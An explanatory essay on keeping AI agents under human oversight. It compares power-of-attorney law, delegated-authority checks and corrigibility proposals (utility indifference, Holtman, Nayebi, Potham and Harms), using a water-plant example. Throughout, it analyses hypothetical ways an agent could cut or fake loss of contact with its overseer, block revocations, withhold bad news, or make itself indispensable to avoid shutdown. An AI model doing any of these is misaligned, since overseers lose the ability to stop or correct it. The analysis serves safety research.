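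The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for US states, counts people as incapacitated if they can't manage their property or business because they are impaired, missing, detained, or abroad and unable to return. The signer of a power of attorney may name someone to determine in writing that the incapacity has begun. If the signer named nobody, or that person can't or won't decide, a physician or licensed psychologist determines whether the signer is impaired, and a lawyer, judge or appropriate government official determines whether the signer is missing, detained or unable to return. Michigan has enacted the same division of these decisions.

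This fallback gives the decision to someone with relevant knowledge who would normally have no stake in it. But the Act's official commentary also allows the signer to give the decision to the representative, which would be the easiest trigger for an AI agent to abuse.

By default, a power under the Act takes effect when the signer executes it, so nobody has to determine whether the signer is incapacitated. According to the commentary, a representative whom the signer can trust later should be trustworthy enough to hold the power now. In a survey cited there, 61% of lawyers reported that their clients preferred immediate powers and 23% that they preferred springing ones, although 89% thought the law should allow springing powers. With an immediate power, the representative gains little from a finding of incapacity except less supervision.

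The same reasoning suggests a test for an emergency list. If the engineer would trust the agent to open the neighbour's valve during an outage, she could permit it in advance to do so on any night when the tanks run low, and close the valve herself if she disagrees. The argument is weaker for decisions she makes much better than the agent, because she has good reason to keep those for herself whenever she can make them.

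The Act also protects a representative who acts in good faith without actual knowledge that the power has ended. This is fair to a person who hasn't heard, but it would be dangerous if applied to AI agents, because an agent could keep a permission by blocking the message that revokes it. To prove bad faith, someone would then have to prove that the agent blocked the message. An expiring permission avoids the problem, but a power under the Act doesn't lapse with time unless the document provides for it.

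### Where the comparison with people fails

The law deals with most abuses afterwards. The High Court ruled on the flour five years after the voyage. The prospect of a later penalty can still give a person good reason to behave, but Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that the financial and criminal penalties that discipline human agents don't reach software. If someone has authority to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150, they may have to pay the other $50 themselves. A court can't collect $50 from an AI agent. It might make the company that runs the agent pay, but that affects the agent only if the company changes how it trains or controls the agent.

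Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. An agent could finish an emergency action before a judge or physician had read the request to confirm that the overseer was absent. If copies of the agent ran a thousand plants, they might all exploit the same loophole at about the same time.

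An AI agent may also be able to cause its overseer's absence much more easily than a human agent could. The captain of the *Argos* didn't start the war that closed Le Havre to his cargo, and a representative can rarely incapacitate someone without committing a serious crime, but an AI agent may only have to restart a modem. A court can often take the owner's absence as given and ask whether the action was reasonable, but the designer of a rule that widens an AI agent's permissions can't, because the agent may have caused the absence.

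### Checking authority at the moment of action

Software usually checks an agent's authority when it issues a credential or opens a session, then relies on that check for everything that follows. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp propose checking again whenever the agent acts. The paper is a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on digital identity standards. The new check would cover whether the person who delegated the task can still authorise, redirect or revoke it. Bucci and colleagues call this the "subject agency state" and define five such states.

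| State | The person's condition | What happens to authority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reachable and coherent | Their current instructions apply |
| Temporarily unavailable | Asleep or travelling for an expected period | Their earlier instructions still apply |
| Impaired | Present but not fully able to confirm or change instructions | The agent may take only actions approved in advance for this state, and new instructions wait |
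| Unresponsive | Out of reach for a sustained period | Authority passes to a designated fiduciary |
| Permanently incapacitated | A qualified assessor has determined this | The designated authority follows wishes recorded earlier |

An engineer asleep at the expected time would be temporarily unavailable, so the agent would keep its existing permissions, as under a freezing rule. If she were unresponsive, her authority would pass to a substitute overseer, a fiduciary with a duty to act in her interest. If the agent were the fiduciary, it would gain her authority, making this a widening rule.

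Bucci and colleagues would have the system refuse by default when it can't establish that an action is authorised. They allow exceptions for emergency access, for safety-critical systems and for cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing, as long as someone has explicitly designed and justified each one. An emergency list fits this description. Before the agent washed a filter, the plant's controller would check whether the engineer could still revoke her permission. With the line down, the controller would get no answer and refuse the wash, but could still let the agent open the neighbour's valve. As Bucci and colleagues acknowledge, a revocation may still arrive too late if the engineer sends it just as the agent acts.

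The proposal offers less protection against an agent that causes the absence. Bucci and colleagues assume that the infrastructure works as designed, and they leave the agent's reliability and integrity to future work. They would infer the person's state from signs such as presence, responsiveness and usual patterns of engagement. An agent that handles the engineer's messages could affect these signs by withholding messages she would normally answer.

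Once the system classified the engineer as impaired, it would no longer treat her new instructions as authoritative, so an agent that got her classified that way could ignore her order to stop. A plant that adopted the scheme should therefore require the agent to obey a stop order from her, whatever state the system has assigned her.

Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to determine a person's state, but suggest that existing law on powers of attorney and guardianship is relevant. The physicians and judges named in the Uniform Power of Attorney Act could determine whether someone has a lasting incapacity, but they couldn't do so in time for a controller that has to decide within seconds whether to open a valve.

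## Building an agent that does not trade contact away

The rules so far restrict what an agent may do without changing its goals. If the engineer at the water plant is about to order a complete stop, an agent whose only goal is clear water can still have a reason to lose contact with her. Some researchers have tried to design agents that lack this reason. They mostly study shutdown buttons, and a link to an overseer adds a difficulty because a storm can also break it. An agent that doesn't trade contact away must not cut contact or fake a loss of contact, and it must restore contact when the line fails.

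The demand to restore contact goes back to *Corrigibility* (2015), in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent to repair broken safety measures or at least tell its programmers about them. They also warned against relying on penalties, which they compared to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. An agent with something to gain by evading its overseer would look for a method that the penalties don't cover, and they considered a system that runs such a search dangerous even if the search fails.

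### Making absence worth no more than contact

Suppose a guard holds a detonator that can destroy an AI if it misbehaves. The AI then has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing that reason by making the AI value the explosion exactly as much as no explosion, without changing its other aims. The AI might still misbehave, but it wouldn't bother to seize the detonator.

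At the water plant, the designer would add a compensation term to the agent's goal that applies only in the engineer's absence:

Corrected value of absence = value of absence − V_A + V_C

V_A and V_C are the averages the agent could expect from absence and contact just before it learned which it would get. With V_A at 10 and V_C at 6, the term subtracts 4 from each hour of absence, making it worth 6, the same as an hour in contact. An agent that cuts off contact then loses the usual 2 in effort and expected penalty and gains nothing, however long the outage lasts. The agent still works properly during a genuine outage, because the higher dose is now worth 6 and the old dose −2, the same difference of 8 as before.

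The term has to subtract 4 whenever the rule counts the engineer as absent, even if the line is working. Otherwise the agent could still gain from false reports of an outage, late messages or floods of requests.

The size of the term must also change with the situation. If the engineer is about to order a complete stop, contact is worth 0, and a fixed subtraction of 4 would leave absence worth 6. The agent would then gain 3.4 by cutting the line for an hour. Armstrong's version avoids this by comparing only futures that share a history up to the event. But people could hardly sort all possible futures this way, and Armstrong warns that leaving the sorting to the AI is potentially dangerous.

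Armstrong would also prefer an event whose probability stays fixed, such as a quantum measurement. Contact is a poor substitute because the agent can influence it. If the agent became certain that the line would fail, it would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the average value of the case where the line works.

Soares and colleagues proved that an agent that values shutdown too little will accept a loss to prevent it, and that one that values shutdown too much will accept a loss to cause it, perhaps by doing enough harm to alarm its programmers. A small error also matters at the plant. If the designer subtracts 3.5 instead of 4, the agent gains 2.5 by cutting the line for ten hours.

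Thornley's proposal for incomplete preferences is less sensitive to such errors. If an agent is indifferent between two outcomes, a slight improvement to one will make it choose that one, but an agent with a gap in its preferences will still have no preference. If there were such a gap between contact and absence, it wouldn't matter whether an hour of absence was worth 6, 10 or 11.

Thornley applies the gap to how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, so it won't give anything up to make a run longer. This removes its reason to block a stop order, but not the reason a widening rule gives it to cut the line. A night with the higher dose and a night without it can both end at six in the morning, and since these runs have the same length, the agent prefers the one with the higher dose and may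 cut the line to get it. The designer would have to extend the gap so that the agent also has no preference between nights that differ in contact.

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long a run lasts. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where they could press a button that delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same world many times in a row and earned less reward for run lengths it had already chosen often. The agents learned to collect coins effectively within each length and to choose between lengths more or less at random. This is encouraging for shutdown, but the same method would be a poor way to train an agent to stay in contact. If cutting the line took no effort, the agent might learn to cut it on about half the nights.

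### Giving the agent a reason to repair the line

An agent that is exactly indifferent to contact, or has no preference about it, has no reason to cut the link to its overseer. Like a safely interruptible agent, it also has no reason to repair the link. Arbital's online reference page *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch among the aims of this research, so an agent that neglects its link falls short of that aim.

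With Armstrong's term, the agent also has no reason to prepare for an outage, because it plans as if the link will hold. A storm forecast wouldn't lead it to fill the tanks. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) found similar behaviour in a simulated car factory. The agent there gets a reward of 1 for each electric car. For each petrol car, it gets 2 until people press a button and loses 2 afterwards. Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the press. With a correction much like Armstrong's, it stops lobbying but also neglects what it will need after the press. It wouldn't give up a single car to prevent a fault that would later stop it from building electric cars.

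Holtman's remedy is an extra term that subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent with the new goal would lack the means to achieve a minimum level of success. With this term, the agent gives up the car and prevents the fault. A designer at the water plant could similarly subtract 10,000 whenever a stop order couldn't get through. The agent would then give up almost anything to repair the line, but it might do little other work. If leaving the line unwatched for an hour raised the chance of a fault by a tenth of a percentage point, watching it would be worth 10 to the agent, as much as its best hour's work.

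A smaller term works better in this example. Suppose the designer subtracts 6 from the value of each hour of absence. An hour of contact is still worth 6 and an hour of absence is now worth 4, so the agent gains nothing by cutting the line. It will make the repair if the outage would otherwise last more than half an hour. It also gains nothing by hiding a genuine outage from the plant's controller, because it would then have to leave the dose alone, which is worth only 2.

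Any subtraction between 4 and 8 gives the agent these preferences on an ordinary night, but no subtraction works when a stop order is on its way. Contact is then worth 0, so absence must be worth no more than 0. But an agent that cut the line and hid the outage could earn 2 an hour by continuing at the old dose, so the controller still has to check the link itself.

Even an indifferent agent may disable a safeguard if doing so has a side benefit. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent could disable the button or press it itself. It left the button alone when either action reduced that step's production by 1%, had no preference when neither affected production, and always took one of the actions when either raised production by 1%. Holtman concludes that disabling the button should take substantial resources. In one example design, a remote centre sends the agent signed messages, and the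 agent treats their absence as an order to stop, which works much like an expiring permission. To keep going without the centre, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the signing key.

At the water plant, by contrast, restarting the modem takes one command. If a restart also cleared a fault that was slowing the agent down, an indifferent agent would restart the modem, even if this put the engineer out of reach.

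Holtman's proofs cover a wide range of simulated and theoretical worlds, but not hostile ones, where something is strong enough to break the agent's safeguards. In a simulation of a hostile world, an outsider offered the agent six extra petrol cars to delete its own correction, and the agent accepted.

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to what the engineer orders, while still giving it a reason to hear the order. *Human Control* describes such a method, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 under the name causal indifference. The agent prepares for every order it might receive but plans as if it couldn't affect which one comes. Suppose it gives equal weight to two cases. In the first, the engineer lets it carry on for an hour, which is worth 6. In the second, she orders a stop, and carrying on would be worth −20. Stopping is worth 0 in either case. With a working line, the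 agent can carry on in the first case and stop in the second, for a total of 6. With a dead line, it can't tell the cases apart, so it does best by stopping in both, for a total of 0. It will therefore repair the line if the effort would reduce its total by less than 6.

This agent also has no reason to cut the line under a widening rule. Even if the hour of carrying on were worth 10, carrying on in both cases would total −10. But the agent could gain by falsely reporting an outage, because it would get the higher dose and still hear any order to stop. It has no reason to keep the engineer informed either, because it plans as if nothing it tells her could change her order.

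### Protecting the overseer's ability to object

An agent that hides the muddy water from the engineer doesn't need to tamper with the line, because she will see no reason to call. *Human Control* addresses this with three conditions, called obedience, vigilance and caution. It proves that an agent that meets all three leaves its overseer no worse off, on average, than under a neutral baseline.

Obedience means that the agent is certain to shut down if the overseer asks. The condition also covers requests that she could have made but didn't. A weaker version requires only that the agent never carries on after an actual request, so an agent could satisfy it by preventing every request. Utility indifference guarantees only the weaker version, and it needs further assumptions to do so.

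Designers also have to decide when a request counts. An agent that cuts the line disobeys if the request counts as soon as the engineer gives it, but remains perfectly obedient if the request counts only when it reaches the plant.

Vigilance is a condition on the overseer, and the agent has to help her meet it. She must ask for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue is worse on average than stopping it. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 to the town on nine nights out of ten and −100 on the other, and stopping it is worth 0. If the agent reports the bad nights, the engineer stops it on those nights and the average is 9. If it reports nothing, every night looks the same to her and the average is −1, so she can be vigilant only by stopping the agent every night. If she takes its silence as reassurance and lets it run, she is not vigilant, even though the line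 works and the agent would have obeyed.

Caution requires that shutting the agent down not leave people, on average, below the neutral baseline. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it let the tanks run nearly dry every evening, for example, the engineer would hesitate to stop it, whatever it did at night.

When the connection is down, the engineer can't ask for anything. An agent bound by these conditions could then continue only work she would have no reason to stop, which gives it a reason to restore contact if that would let it do more. *Human Control* acknowledges that requiring constant supervision may be impractical. It also considers an agent that stops whenever the overseer should want it to, whether or not she orders it to. Such an agent can work unsupervised, but it needs to know her values, and it may disobey her if she changes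 her mind.

Vigilance and caution raise a similar problem, because checking either one directly requires knowing the overseer's true utility function. If designers knew that function, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for orders. In practice, they would have to rely on approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. The proof requires certainty that the agent is vigilant, but *Human Control* predicts that existing methods will sometimes fall short of that.

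### Ranking access to the switch above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores, weighted so that safety outweighs the task. In descending order of weight, the scores cover waiting for the human's decision, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task.

If the task can add or subtract at most 10, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the theorem's conditions in the simplest case. Acting without asking changes the first score from +1 to −1, so the agent loses 86, while a better result on the task can gain it at most 20.

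Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, the agent's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch as it was and tell the truth. Unlike the earlier results for that game, this holds whatever each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes. A second theorem puts an upper limit on how often errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning can lead it to violate the safety conditions.

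The human in this game always answers a request, so the theorem doesn't cover a human who fails to respond. An agent that followed the ranking would probably leave its request pending through an outage, as it would under a freezing rule, because waiting has the greatest weight.

The scores discourage the agent from cutting the line to its overseer, because that would remove access to the switch. The truthfulness score also discourages it from falsely reporting an outage. But an agent that sends no message gets full marks for truthfulness, so this score doesn't discourage it from delaying bad news.

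Repair is a bigger problem, because the switch score penalises any change in whether the switch works, including an improvement. If a storm has broken the line, the agent loses up to 30 for restoring access to the switch, as much as it would for breaking a working line. A designer could fix this by rewarding a working switch instead of an unchanged one, but would then have to check that the theorem still holds.

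Nayebi also extends the theorem to many rounds. In the July 2025 version, the safety margins must exceed a quantity that grows with the weight the agent gives to future rewards. The paper's definitions imply that this is possible only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. A reward of 10 three rounds away would then count for less than 0.014. The result therefore applies only to agents that hardly plan ahead, and such agents have little reason to cut contact for permissions they would get later.

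Nayebi acknowledges that current measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. If an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate the safety conditions. Auditors can check it efficiently only over a limited number of steps.

### Making correction the agent's only goal

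In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training a model so that its one overriding goal is to help its overseer guide, correct and control it. The agent at the water plant would then care about clear water only because the engineer had asked for it.

All three demands follow from this goal, because cutting the line or inventing an outage would make it harder for the engineer to correct the agent, and repairing a broken line would make it easier. An agent with no other goals wouldn't object to a harmful order, so Potham and Harms also call for technical limits that apply whatever the overseer orders.

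When the overseer is silent, the agent should be most careful about outcomes she couldn't undo. Potham and Harms want it to seek guidance before irreversible or ambiguous decisions, but in one of their training examples an agent acts without asking. It finds a refrigerator door open and closes it, because its overseer can easily warm the food later if she wanted it warm, but can't save food that has spoiled. It then reports what it did.

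The same reasoning would let the water plant's agent open the neighbouring town's valve. It doesn't show whether the agent should raise the chemical dose, since muddy water in the mains is as hard to undo as the extra chemical. Shutting the plant down while the tanks last would leave that decision to the engineer.

Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because an agent that wants its overseer to be able to correct it has a reason to get better at helping her do so. This is still a hypothesis, and the effect depends on the overseer being able to reach the agent. An agent that accepts every correction it receives but neglects the communication channel may miss the corrections that would get it to maintain that channel.

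The table compares the proposals on the assumption that the agent really has the intended goal.

| Proposal | Avoids cutting contact | Avoids faking its loss | Restores contact | When the overseer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact compensation term | Yes, if cutting has no side benefit and takes some effort | Yes, if the term follows the trigger and faking takes some effort | No | Uses the permissions the rule gives it |
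| Incomplete preferences, extended to contact | Yes, if cutting takes some effort | Yes, if the gap follows the trigger and faking takes some effort | No | Uses the permissions the rule gives it |
| Compensation with Holtman's extra term, adapted to the link | Yes | Yes, if the compensation follows the trigger and faking takes some effort | Yes | Tries to restore the path for a stop order |
| Causal indifference to orders | Yes, if ignoring a stop order counts as bad enough | No | Yes, if the repair takes little enough effort | Stops, if ignoring an order counts as bad enough |
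| Obedience, vigilance and caution | Yes, if an order counts when the overseer gives it | Only if faking would break one of the conditions | Only if contact lets it do more | Stops any work she would have reason to stop |
| Nayebi's ranked scores | Yes, in one round | Yes, but it may withhold news | No | Probably keeps waiting, but the theorem doesn't cover silence |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protects what she couldn't restore and reports afterwards |

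### What training may teach instead

Even if a designer chooses the right goal, training may not produce an agent that has it, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose a warning light comes on in every simulated outage, and the agent earns a reward for repairing the line. It might learn to value contact or to keep the light off. Either goal would lead to the same behaviour until the agent could reach the light's wiring and turn the light off without repairing the line.

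Potham and Harms criticise current training methods for shaping surface behaviour without changing what drives it. In their research agenda, they propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to test whether corrigibility persists as models grow. They also propose tests for models that only pretend to accept correction.

A compensation term is also hard to apply to a trained network, which doesn't come with the written utility function that Armstrong assumes designers can read and change. Designers could put the term into the training reward instead. In the earlier training example, the agent earned an average of 8.8 on nights when it restarted the modem and 6.2 on other nights, so restarts became more common. If the reward for absence fell by 4, the averages would be 5 and 6, and training would make restarts rarer.

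This wouldn't teach the agent to repair the line. If the effort of a repair counted as 1, a night with a repair would earn 5 and a night of absence would earn 6, so the agent would learn to leave the line broken. If the reward for absence fell by 6 instead, a night of absence would earn 4 and training would favour the repair. Either way, the agent would learn from simulated outages, and it might behave differently in an outage the designers hadn't thought of.

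Because *Human Control* defines its conditions by what an agent does and what follows, designers can test for them without first working out the network's goals. But tests can't establish the certainty that the proof requires. If an agent repaired the line in all 300 independent test outages, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. That estimate would also apply only to outages like those tested, and an agent that recognised the test might behave differently at the plant.
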